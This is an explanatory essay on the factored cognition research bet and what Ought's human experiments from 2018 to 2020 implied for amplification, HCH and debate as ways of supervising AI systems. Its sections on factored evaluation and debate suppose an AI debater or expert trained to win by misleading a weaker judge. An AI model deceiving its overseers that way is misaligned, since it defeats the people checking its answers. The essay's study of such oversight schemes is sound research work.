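# What decomposition experiments imply for the factored cognition research bet

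## The bet, and why it was tested on people

Factored cognition is the idea that a group of workers can do a hard piece of thinking by splitting it into small, mostly self-contained tasks, with each worker seeing only their own part. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco. Several plans for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors work only if some version of the idea is true. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought and researchers at OpenAI tested it on people. The results were mixed, and researchers still disagree about what they imply for those plans, largely because they disagree about what the bet was.

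In 2019 Ought compiled a set of estimation problems, including how much all the world's beards weigh. Suppose a worker receives this question and writes down three subquestions: how many adult men are there, what share of them have a beard, and how much does an average beard weigh? Three other people answer one question each. The person estimating the weight of a beard never sees the population figure and need not know why anyone is asking. The first worker then multiplies the three numbers. Anyone who finds their part too hard can split it again, for example by estimating the share of bearded men in each region. The result is a decomposition tree, in which questions branch into subquestions and the answers pass back up to the top.

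In *Factored Cognition*, a talk about Ought's main project, Andreas Stuhlmüller (2018) described how this would work in practice. Each question gets its own workspace, where one person can take notes, ask subquestions or reply. A different person handles each workspace, for perhaps 15 minutes, so nobody builds up an understanding of the problem that isn't written down. Workers can also pass around pointers to large objects, such as books, without reading them.

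Beards are an easy case because the formula is obvious. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches that page has solved many simpler problems and picked up concepts and hunches. A crowd of people with 15 minutes each would have to replace all of that with something written down, and he said it wasn't entirely clear to him how they could.

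### Three plans that need the idea

Iterated distillation and amplification (amplification or IDA for short) is a way of training a model on tasks that no human can demonstrate or grade. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) teamed a human expert H with several copies of the current model X. H reads a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions one at a time, and then answers the original question. They called this team Amplify^H(X) and trained X to predict its answers. The improved X then joins the team and the cycle repeats. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively alone. Then X learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer unaided, which lets H answer questions that break into simple ones, and so on. Progress stops if H with several copies of X does no better than one copy, because X then has nothing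 left to learn from the team.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of this process. Ought's *Factored Cognition* project page describes the idea without using the name. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can in turn delegate to 100 copies of its own, two levels of assistants give 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought, though nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes. HCH is the same tree with no limit on its depth. In the notation of Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M, and amplification trains M to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation became perfect, M would equal Amp(M), so M would behave like a human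 who can consult M. HCH is therefore roughly the best this kind of amplification could do with flawless training. If no tree of workers with so little time each can do research-level physics, however large the tree, better machine learning won't make the plan work.

Debate's resemblance to factored cognition is less obvious, since nobody hands out subtasks. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only the single path that the debate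 follows. Irving and colleagues hoped that this path would be good evidence about the whole tree if both players were strong. Their central assumption was that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Their cleanest example is counting the primes among the first 2^n numbers. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After n rounds, or thirty for a range of about a billion numbers, one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from that check, the judge only has to add and subtract. Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem that, with perfect play, a judge who can only run fast (polynomial-time) checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest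 amount of memory, however long it takes. They added that the theorem was only an analogy for debates before human judges.

The prime count can be split into halves that the judge could in principle check separately. Debate needs the questions people care about to split in a similar way. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likens debate to factored cognition, because a debate eventually narrows to a claim that is easy to verify, much as factored cognition ends in subtasks that a person can manage. If the case for a true answer contains no such claims, the honest debater can't give the judge anything to check. One difference is that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate the answer comes from a player with a stake in the outcome.

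### How strong a claim

The factored cognition hypothesis is that this sort of splitting can handle complex tasks well enough to match other ways of doing them. People have meant quite different things by it, and it helps to keep three strengths apart:

- **Weak:** workers can split some useful tasks.
- **Middle:** workers can split most of the tasks that matter for alignment, such as judging whether a proposed action is safe.
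- **Strong:** workers can split any task that a model can do, and the resulting system does not fall behind one trained end to end, that is, optimised on its final output with no constraint on the steps in between.

The beard question is nearly enough to establish the weak form, but Ought aimed higher. Stuhlmüller asked whether decomposition can recover what a single person working over time can do "for essentially all important tasks", and whether large enough trees can exceed every other systematic approach to problem-solving. These questions correspond fairly well to the middle and strong forms. Irving and colleagues also hoped for something close to the strong form, since they wanted trained debaters to be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures, so that they could compete with unsafe alternatives. How much of the strong form a safety plan requires is a separate question.

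A question-answering tree can run any algorithm. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this in 2018 with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Once he had worked through two small expressions by hand, the software could replay his steps to evaluate every later expression by itself. But Stuhlmüller had already explained why this ability does little to establish the strong form. If decomposition fails on some problem, it will be because people working in short, isolated turns could not come up with the right program, even though the tree could have run it.

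Nor does a huge tree refute the hypothesis, at least for amplification. Christiano and colleagues granted that solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. In their scheme nobody ever runs the full tree. Each round of training adds one level of splitting, and the finished model is free to reach the answer by some entirely different route. The fair comparison with end-to-end training is therefore between two finished models, and the size of the tree that the first one imitates is beside the point. (An experimenter who pays people by the hour is in a less comfortable position.)

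All three forms are about capability, meaning whether the tree can do the work. They don't address whether a system built this way would try to do what its supervisors want. Stuhlmüller originally hoped that any bad outcome could only happen through a series of steps that humans had endorsed, which he called far from a guarantee. In later notes on the talk, he was more careful and wrote that factored cognition is "not an approach to alignment on its own". Someone would still have to explain how to turn it into an aligned model.

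A reader of Stuhlmüller's transcript sharpened this worry by asking why anyone should split the task if the model learns only from the top-level questions and answers, and training discards the tree. A small group of experts reasoning normally would produce the same kind of data more cheaply. The small legible steps were supposed to be the safety benefit, and distillation discards them. The reader allowed that splitting makes sense when a task is too difficult for a human to do at all. That seems to me the right reading of the amplification plan, because for such tasks the tree is the only source of correct answers. But it means that successful splitting gives the model good answers to imitate without showing what happens inside the model when it imitates them.

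### Why people stood in for models

In the first amplification experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and replaced the human with a hand-written algorithm that split each problem into parts. The model trained by amplification learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. This was evidence that the training loop is stable, but they conceded that the experiments could not show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

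Ought's 2019 update said its main reason for working with human participants was that machine learning systems were "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning". Its own attempt with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, matched human ways of splitting estimation questions only 15% of the time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) reached the same conclusion about debate, in which two models would argue before a human judge. It called machine learning "currently too primitive to do many interesting tasks" and proposed that people play the models' parts. The paper compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a person secretly plays the machine, except that everyone in the debate experiments would know the debaters were people.

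The substitution assumes that a person with 15 minutes, or with a few hundred characters of a text, is limited on an ordinary problem in the same way that an unaided human will one day be limited on a problem beyond human reach. It also assumes that a few dozen people can tell us something about a tree with millions of nodes. People get tired, cost money and differ in skill, whereas copies of a model are cheap and identical. Stuhlmüller treated all the humans in his theory as interchangeable to keep it simple, and said that this was obviously false. For debate, the substitution also assumes that a person paid to mislead a judge is a fair stand-in for a model that training has rewarded for winning.

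### Christiano's case for Ought

Paul Christiano, who had helped devise both amplification and debate, defended this approach in a post on the forum LessWrong on 25 July 2019. He called Ought "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment" and disclosed that he was a donor and board member. Ought was spending around $1 million a year.

By then Ought had moved from factored generation, where workers split up the job of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, where they split up the job of judging someone else's answer. Christiano framed this as a delegation problem, in which a principal wants experts to work on something hard but can't tell good work from bad. He asked whether the principal could divide the evaluation into pieces, give those to other experts, and use the same mechanism to keep the other experts honest. In the experiments, an honest expert and a malicious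 expert each offer an answer, and a judge who knows too little to choose between them asks subquestions. The malicious expert can corrupt the answers to those too, so the same contest repeats for the subquestions.

He argued that the experiments were relevant to AI roughly because training optimises a model for some measurable objective, and in the best case the model then behaves like an expert whose pay depends on that objective. He concluded that it is critical to find an objective that gives experts a reason to reveal what they know, and that studying human experts is a good way to look for one. He thought alignment might literally involve training AI systems to replace the humans in Ought's experiments, and he wanted those experiments working well at scale before models were powerful enough to take part. He also expected to learn enough along the way to revise the scheme substantially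 or reject it.

One reader asked whether economists had already studied this. Christiano replied that work on contracts and incentives usually assumes the principal can eventually observe the truth or the outcome, at least in part. He thought real institutions rely on trusted experts, on trusted people who can follow an expert's explanation, or on results that show up later. He knew of no institution that did well without at least one of these. The lack of a known example makes the experiments look more worthwhile but also less likely to succeed.

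### What a success or a failure would mean

Ought described its own aims more modestly. By July 2018 it had run only informal tests with single users. It planned a trial with about five people as an inexpensive way to learn how much harder splitting up a task becomes when the workers are truly isolated. At the end of that year, Ought said its long-term goal was to understand how far people can solve hard cognitive tasks piecemeal, and which tools and strategies help. It called its experiments so far exploratory and said they were not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

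A later exchange in the comments on Rafael Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020) helps clarify the dispute over the results. Harth asked whether amplification could work even if no group of time-limited people ever solved the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Rohin Shah, who was summarising the sequence for his Alignment Newsletter, thought it could. He didn't expect a small number of humans to solve such an exercise without extra tricks, such as reusing earlier answers or automating some of the splitting. He said Ought had mostly looked for experiments whose success would let someone build a safety plan, not for ones whose failure would imply that factored cognition doesn't work.

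Some invented numbers show how much a success and a failure can differ as evidence. Suppose a small group would solve the textbook exercise 10% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by ten, while a failure multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which barely changes them. Suppose instead that the task is much easier, and groups would manage it 95% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 50% of the time if it is false. A failure then cuts the odds to a tenth, and a success nearly doubles them.

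Shah's description fits the challenge problems that Stuhlmüller announced in 2018, which included textbook exercises and tricky mathematical puzzles. It also fits the puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, on which Ought's participants spent about 47 hours in the second half of that year. It fits Ought's other experiments from those months less well. They took about 50 hours of participants' time and mostly used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. One person can answer those questions in five to ten minutes.

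## What the experiments of 2018 to 2020 found

### Programming in relay

In the earliest experiment with a large group, which ran from September to November 2018, volunteers programmed in relay with a time limit and few other rules. The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. Then someone new to the puzzle took over for another ten minutes, and so on until a player's program produced the right answer, which the Project Euler website can confirm. One of the easier puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of two or more positive whole numbers. Most of the puzzles would have taken a player working alone between 20 and 90 minutes.

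Ought (2018) did not structure the relay as a decomposition tree because it wanted to see which strategies people would invent if nothing forced them to ask and answer subquestions. Players could read the original puzzle and everything their predecessors had left, so only the ten-minute limit kept them from understanding the whole problem. On a hard puzzle, reading the problem and the notes could take the full ten minutes. In that case, a player could contribute only by taking on a small task that an earlier player had already defined.

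In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, built chains of more than five players on 25 of them, worked for about 48 hours and solved four. (Ought's own count at the end of 2018 was slightly lower, at 98 people and 47 hours.)

Four of the 40 problems were solved and the other 36 were unfinished. Because a relay only ended when someone found the answer, 10% is not a success rate. Ought counted 281 turns, or about seven per problem. That is about 70 minutes, which is within the range that one person would have needed without any handovers. Volunteers averaged fewer than three turns each, and Ought noticed that people usually took several turns to grasp what the game required. A good player made a small contribution and left the next player better off than they had been, rather than pushing the solution as far as possible in ten minutes.

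Some of the unfinished problems came very close to being solved. After 13 turns on "A Scoop of Blancmange", the answer was wrong by about one part in a hundred million, which still counts as unsolved. "Prize Strings", by contrast, took three turns.

The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on "Pandigital Step Numbers", a problem that involves counting long numbers containing every digit from 0 to 9. The players' code recorded which digits had appeared, but one line wrongly marked the first digit of the number as absent. No player found the mistake in their ten minutes, and the organisers thought it had probably contributed to the chain's failure. Someone working alone could easily have made the same mistake, but could also have spent an hour looking for it.

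The players invented some useful habits. They labelled their notes so that others could see what to skip, wrote tests for parts of the program, and kept lists of next steps. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and only having time to read it. The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a clear request, such as a fast test for whether a number is prime. Anyone who can program can write that test without knowing what it is for. Requests like this are factored cognition on a small scale, and the players made them without any rule requiring it.

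The organisers drew few conclusions when they wrote up the experiment in July 2020. Their main lesson was that relay is "probably less efficient" for inexperienced players on this kind of problem. They said "probably" because they hadn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. Players with more practice might also have done better. Ought had already pointed out that some participants could not have solved the puzzles under any conditions, which makes it hard to blame a given failure on splitting up the problem.

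### From producing answers to judging them

In November and December 2018, Ought ran a different series of experiments that did enforce the tree. Ought (2018) had suggested in July that a human manager could assign the tasks, but this was harder for the manager than expected, so Ought added an automatic scheduler to Mosaic, its web app for question trees. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations then met online for seven one-hour sessions. In most sessions they worked on SAT reading questions and had 90 seconds per workspace.

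Ought estimated that the group needed at least one to two hours to answer a question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes. Comparing the extremes of those ranges, the group took between 6 and 24 times as long. The participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought felt confident that they could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time per question. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and added that the experiments had probably not reached the hard core of the problem.

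The 90-second limit made people frantic, which may have made the task unnecessarily hard. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters of each. Both later experiments restricted reading instead of time.

In March 2019, Ought made a larger change and switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. It illustrates the difference with the question of which nouns a sentence contains. In factored generation, participants have to list the nouns, whereas in factored evaluation they decide which of two candidate answers, say "dog" and "cat", is better. If they can't tell, they split up the comparison.

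The size of the trees was part of the reason. To keep them manageable, Ought had introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. The ordinary participants could then concentrate on the difficult branches. Ought reasoned that an adversary could choose those branches, and would win by finding a question that decomposition can't handle. With experts who know the answers, an adversary searching for weak points, and workers who see very little, the experiment is already close to factored evaluation.

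Ought also saw little point in building an answer from small pieces if an expert could simply supply it. It would accept answers from machine learning systems trained end to end, as long as someone could assess the answers. Assessing an answer is often easier than producing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it.

The switch to comparing answers also had a reason specific to machine learning. A model can be trained to imitate a tree that produces answers, but if it can't imitate the tree exactly, the tree provides no measure of how bad a given deviation is. A tree that compares answers provides that measure and can serve as a reward. Stuhlmüller described the switch as a move from amplification with imitation learning to amplification with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of examples.

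The switch to evaluation also changed what the experiments were testing. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, a tree has to perform as well as a system trained end to end. A tree that only evaluates can let such a system produce the answers, so it just has to tell better answers from worse ones. But it has to do so while someone tries to make the worse answer look better, a problem the relay players and the SAT groups never faced. A failure at one of these tasks therefore isn't necessarily a failure at the other.

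### The question-answering games

The first factored evaluation experiments were a game about a text that the judge could not read in full. A typical question was what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. An honest expert and a malicious expert each read the whole review and proposed an answer. The judge had to choose between the answers while reading no more than 650 characters in total. Under Ought's rules, the judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. The experts could mislead the judge in any way except by lying about what was written at a given place in the text, so quotations were the only claims the judge could trust to be accurate.

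Each question started a new game with a different judge, as in the repeating contest that Christiano described. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from 2019, gives the example of Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. The judge has never heard of the project and must choose between two answers about whether it could have worked. The judge asks for the best argument that the first answer beats the second, and then how strong that argument is. A new judge sees only this last question and two competing replies to it, and may ask further questions. Eventually a judge can choose using only the few lines in front of them, and the results go back to the judges who asked the questions.

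For the method to work, the honest answer has to win consistently, even against a very capable malicious expert. By October 2019, Ought was reporting more than 60 participants and more than 150 hours of work a week, but it wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on these reading questions. Its report gives no figure for how often the honest expert won, but it describes what went wrong with the game as a way of running experiments.

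One problem was that the trees were still very large. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and the tree never produced an answer to the original question. If every judge uses all six questions, a tree reaches 42 subquestions in two levels (6 + 36) and 258 in three.

Ought responded with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agreed on a single path through the tree and conceded everything else to each other. This makes the game finish, and also makes it look a lot like debate, where the judge sees one line of argument and has to trust that the players chose it well. (OpenAI was running its own experiments on debate with human participants around the same time.)

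Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge once people had rules, feedback and a reason to win. Participants did develop tactics, but many exploited the particular rules or the habits of music reviewers and were unlikely to help with other questions. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on strategy, preferably with some background in probability and logic. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and combining their choices.

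Some of the proposed strategies relied on the experts to solve part of the problem. In one, the judge always asked which procedure to use for choosing between the two answers, and then followed it. In another, called Factored Justification, each expert had to start by writing out a complete argument in a standard format, so that judges could check it piece by piece. Ought didn't consider any of them sufficient and decided to design strategies in house and test them on much smaller trees, starting with a single layer.

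### Claim trees

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought published in January 2020, dropped the back-and-forth and kept the written-out argument. For each trial, Ought picked a Roger Ebert film review at random. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument, for instance by showing that a supporting quotation was out of context.

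Judges saw only one step of the argument, without the review itself, and rated how likely that step was to hold. Some judges received the main claim with its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true. Others received a single subclaim with supporting quotations and a rebuttal, each limited to 200 characters in total. No judge had to follow the whole argument, which is the main difference from debate as Irving and colleagues described it, where the judge usually sees the entire exchange.

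Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim and had to guess. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added the layer of subclaims, which gave an average of 4.2 steps per tree. Ought built 51 trees, and 49 of them had at least four judgments on every step. The experts believed 24 of these 49 claims were true and 25 were false. Judges made 2,722 judgments across the three versions, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

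At depth 0, judges had to guess whether each claim was true or false, and they were right about only 20 of 51. This confirmed that they couldn't tell whether a claim was true from the claim alone.

To turn the ratings into a verdict, Ought had to choose a percentile and a threshold. The percentile determined how different judges' ratings of a step were combined. For example, at the 25th percentile, ratings of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% combine to 17.5%. A step passed if its combined rating exceeded the threshold, and a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

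For depth 2, Ought settled on the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest rating anyone gave. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, and a single one below 23% was in effect enough to reject the claim.

Under this rule, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and rejected 14. It accepted 1 of the 25 false claims and rejected 24. Three standard measures follow from these counts:

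- **Precision** is the share of accepted claims that were true: 10 out of 11, or 0.91.
- **Recall** is the share of true claims that the method accepted: 10 out of 24, or 0.42.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that were right: 10 + 24 = 34 out of 49, or 0.69.

A rule that called every claim false would be right 25 times out of 49, an accuracy of 0.51. The judges' ratings gave nine more correct verdicts than that. Ought cared most about precision, which makes sense if the purpose is to avoid approving bad work, and by that standard the result looks good. True claims passed 42% of the time and false ones 4% of the time, so learning that a claim had passed would multiply the odds that it was true by about ten. But the method also rejected more than half of the true claims.

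Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, picking the settings for each depth that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. It had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but decided that the set-up had changed too much for that threshold to be useful. Some settings would look good by luck, and only testing them on new trees could show whether these were lucky. Ought did publish depth-2 rates for other settings, and the table gives the counts that those rates imply.

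| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Reject every claim | | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.51 |

Moving the threshold from 23% to 29% makes little difference, but giving up the near-veto makes a large one. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which is perhaps what someone would have picked without looking at the results, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only about 1.6. (Ought's discussion of errors at this setting counts nine false positives, but the published precision of 0.60 fits eight, since nine would make it 0.57.) With the median judge and a threshold of 75%, the method gets two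 more claims right than rejecting every claim would.

The ratings explain some of this fragility. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Most steps had an average rating above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. Averaging would therefore have let many false claims through, while using the lowest rating caught problems that only one judge had spotted.

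The sample is also small. An accuracy of 34 out of 49 is compatible with a long-run rate between roughly 0.55 and 0.80, before allowing for the choice of settings. The precision of 0.91 is based on only eleven accepted claims, and accepting two more false claims would have brought it below the 80% that Ought required.

The ratings still gave some indication of which claims were false. When Ought scored each step by the 25th percentile of its ratings, nine false claims and only one true claim had a weakest step below 25%. If the ratings were unrelated to the truth, a split at least this lopsided in this direction would occur less than 1% of the time. Ought also chose this analysis after the fact, so the figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, but the judges were probably not just guessing.

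### Did splitting the argument help?

For factored cognition, the comparison between depth 2 and depth 1 matters more than the comparison with guessing, because it tests whether splitting an argument adds anything. A depth-1 tree has a single step, and its judges see the claim, the supporting quotations and the rebuttals together, so the argument hasn't been split. If depth-1 judges beat guessing, that shows that a few well-chosen quotations carry information about a review.

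At its best settings, depth 1 had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. Depth 2 was a little better on all three, but Ought said its results don't show whether the difference is significant. It also pointed out that the depth-2 judges who evaluated the main claim saw up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotations. Some of the extra text was uninformative boilerplate, however.

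The figures for the different depths also don't cover exactly the same trees. Ought states that it restricted the analysis to the 49 trees with enough judgments. The depth-2 counts sum to 49, but the depth-0 and depth-1 counts each sum to 51, with one extra true claim and one extra false one. The depth-1 method got 33 of its 51 verdicts right. Removing the two extra trees would leave it with 31 to 33 correct out of 49, against 34 for depth 2. Depth 2 therefore leads by one to three trees, far too few to support a conclusion in either direction.

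### The attempts with GPT-2

While people were playing the question-answering games, Ought also tried to automate some of the splitting with GPT-2. The first project used Complex Web Questions, a collection of questions that need more than one search, such as which film featuring the actor Leo Howard runs for 113 minutes. GPT-2 broke each question into subquestions, and the system looked these up on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

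The other project used estimation problems that Ought had collected. To estimate the number of cells in an adult frog of one tiny species, for example, the model was supposed to split the problem into finding the volume of the frog, finding the volume of one of its cells, and dividing the first by the second. GPT-2 could learn to do this only from examples in a very rigid format. Its splits agreed with human ones 15% of the time, but this measure is strict because it counts a different but equally sensible split as a miss.

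Ought also measured how quickly the model improved with more examples. Earlier research had found, across several kinds of task, that halving a model's prediction error requires multiplying the data by a fixed factor, which depends on the task. Estimating this factor from small samples helped Ought decide which format to use before collecting more data. Ought called the two projects "initial (weak) evidence" that training general language models to decompose questions might be promising, and models of that generation could hardly have supported a stronger claim.

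### What "mixed" means here

People often call these results mixed, which is fair, but the word covers rather different situations.

The relay produced a few clear successes and many attempts that stopped too early to count as failures. The four solved puzzles support the weak form of the hypothesis, that people can split some useful tasks. They provide little evidence about the middle form, because judging whether an AI system's proposal is safe takes longer than the few seconds needed to check a Project Euler answer.

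The results of the question-answering games were weaker than "mixed" suggests. The games did not show that honest answers win reliably, nor did they measure how often honest answers lose. They did provide evidence against one hope behind the switch to evaluation, that it would avoid the enormous trees of factored generation, because the evaluation trees also became enormous with human judges.

In the claim trees, the method had a modest ability to catch false claims, and a scoring rule that Ought fitted afterwards made that ability look more robust than it was. Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, and expected a depth-5 tree to reliably settle more claims than a depth-2 tree. But it ended its factored evaluation experiments with people at the end of 2019, before anyone had established that two layers of argument were better than one. It went on to build Elicit, which at first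 helped people make forecasts.

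## Reading one: the results count against the hypothesis

The simplest explanation for Ought's disappointing results is that people are bad at splitting up hard problems. In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that nobody should have needed an experiment to learn this, because anyone who has worked for a while at a company with more than a dozen people has seen it happen. He guessed that factored cognition mostly appeals to researchers fresh out of university. He labelled the post an uharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions, and said his considered opinions were usually kinder.

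### What companies show

Wentworth calls HCH "the Infinite Bureaucracy" because its workers delegate to underlings who have underlings of their own. The obvious defence is that everyone in HCH is trying to help, while real bureaucracies suffer from departmental politics. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are also trying to help.

His essay *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* gives an example in which nobody misbehaves. The marketing department of a car dealership advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones, so they are confused when a customer calls about one. The two departments don't sit together and rarely talk. Even if marketing shared its list, someone would have to turn it into a form that the salespeople could use. A companion essay, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, covers that last step, with examples ranging from the temperature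 controls on a fridge to the boundaries between departments. Selling cars is much easier to divide up than research, yet the dealership still has trouble coordinating its departments.

Wentworth made a similar argument about sandwiching, a type of experiment the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed about a year earlier. In sandwiching, non-experts use a model on a task whose answers experts can check, and try to do as well as the experts. Wentworth thought the outcome was predictable. A business owner knows what a contract is for and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expected the two to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He had seen the same thing in product design, where a designer who can code does much better than a designer working with an engineer. People have had centuries to solve this problem and plenty of money to gain from solving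 it, but they still have no general solution.

The lawyer and the owner can talk for as long as they like, which workers in a decomposition tree can't, so in that respect the comparison is generous to factored cognition. But it also sets a high bar. Owners who hire lawyers do usually get a contract they can do business with. If a safety plan only needs reliable verdicts on whether a proposed action is safe, a result that falls short of the ideal expert might be good enough. The example does more damage to the strong form of the hypothesis, in which the tree has to keep up with a system that holds all the knowledge in one place. (One reader also objected that sandwiching is a way of scoring any oversight technique, whether or not the technique involves splitting.)

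Another reader found it obvious that groups accomplish things individuals can't, and pointed to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Practically all of those that sold or went public for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth thought success leads to hiring more than the reverse, and recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. His main answer was that 100 people get more done in a month than one person, since they work 100 times as many hours. But factored cognition requires them to get the work done without anyone doing a large chunk of it.

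He agreed that some problems split well, as production lines and competitive markets show, and he was more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he denied that people can split problems in general, and he thought a failure on just one of alignment's many subproblems could make the whole plan fail.

A third reader offered what he called a crackpot model, based on a handful of mostly programming projects, in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A team of 100 would then produce ten times as much as one person. If the model held well beyond the data, Ought's imaginary tree of 10,101 workers with 15 minutes each would use about 2,500 hours of labor to do what one person could do in about 25. No employer would pay for that, but 25 hours of thought is still far more than anyone can do in 15 minutes, which is what the hypothesis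 requires. Inefficiency alone therefore doesn't refute it. For Wentworth's argument to work, there must be important problems on which extra people stop helping altogether. Companies are a poor place to look for those, because a company has little reason to hire more people for a problem that it can't divide among them.

The evidence from companies still has some force. Employees keep their context for months or years, attend the same meetings and can walk over to someone's desk. If even they lose important information between departments, it's hard to see why strangers with ten minutes each would do better.

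### Checking the relay against the theory

Wentworth treated Ought's programming relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, supposedly usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. Wentworth wrote that this basically matched Ought's own account.

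Wentworth's account partly matches Ought's. Ought agreed that some documents became messy, and one player described spending entire turns reading. But Ought did not report any player solving a problem alone. On "Prize Strings", it found that the players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer. On "Empty Chairs", seven people gradually improved a difficult piece of mathematics, although they never finished it. Turns also lasted ten minutes, not the five that Wentworth gave while admitting he wasn't sure.

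The dates matter more. Wentworth recalled that he first heard about HCH and an upcoming Ought experiment from Christiano in the summer of 2019, and that he asked what the fallback plan was for when the experiments "inevitably fail completely". The relay had ended more than half a year earlier, but Ought only published the results in July 2020, so he may well not have known them. The experiments still to come were on judging answers, and "fail completely" is too strong for the claim trees, which produced a weak signal. His guess was therefore either correct about the relay, whose result already existed, or half correct about the later experiments.

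Even a perfect forecast would not show that Wentworth's explanation is right. Inexperienced players with ten minutes each would probably have struggled whether or not skilled people can split hard problems. Rohin Shah also foresaw much of the outcome before anyone had played, and he remained more hopeful about factored cognition than Wentworth. Buck Shlegeris, who came up with the relay, expected the results to depend heavily on the task. He guessed that building the front end of a web application in ten-minute turns would take him less than twice as long as usual. But he doubted that any number of copies of him, working in the same way and without translation tools, could translate a complicated English sentence into good French. Most of the support for reading one therefore comes from companies, and the relay adds only a little.

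### Why teams work when they do

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with a background in engineering, commented on Wentworth's post that ten people can design a better and more complex product than any one of them could. But in the teams he had been on, members constantly explained things to each other until their understandings of the task overlapped heavily. He was confident that the project would collapse if the ten were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

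His reason was that a division of labour rests on simplified descriptions of the parts, and these always leave out something that turns out to matter. At his last job, he often worked on the algorithms, read specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and figured out what the customers needed. He wasn't particularly good at all of these tasks. But sometimes the best way to fix a problem with the laser is to change the algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappears once someone notices that the customer never needed the feature. Such solutions are hard to spot unless one person knows about both parts.

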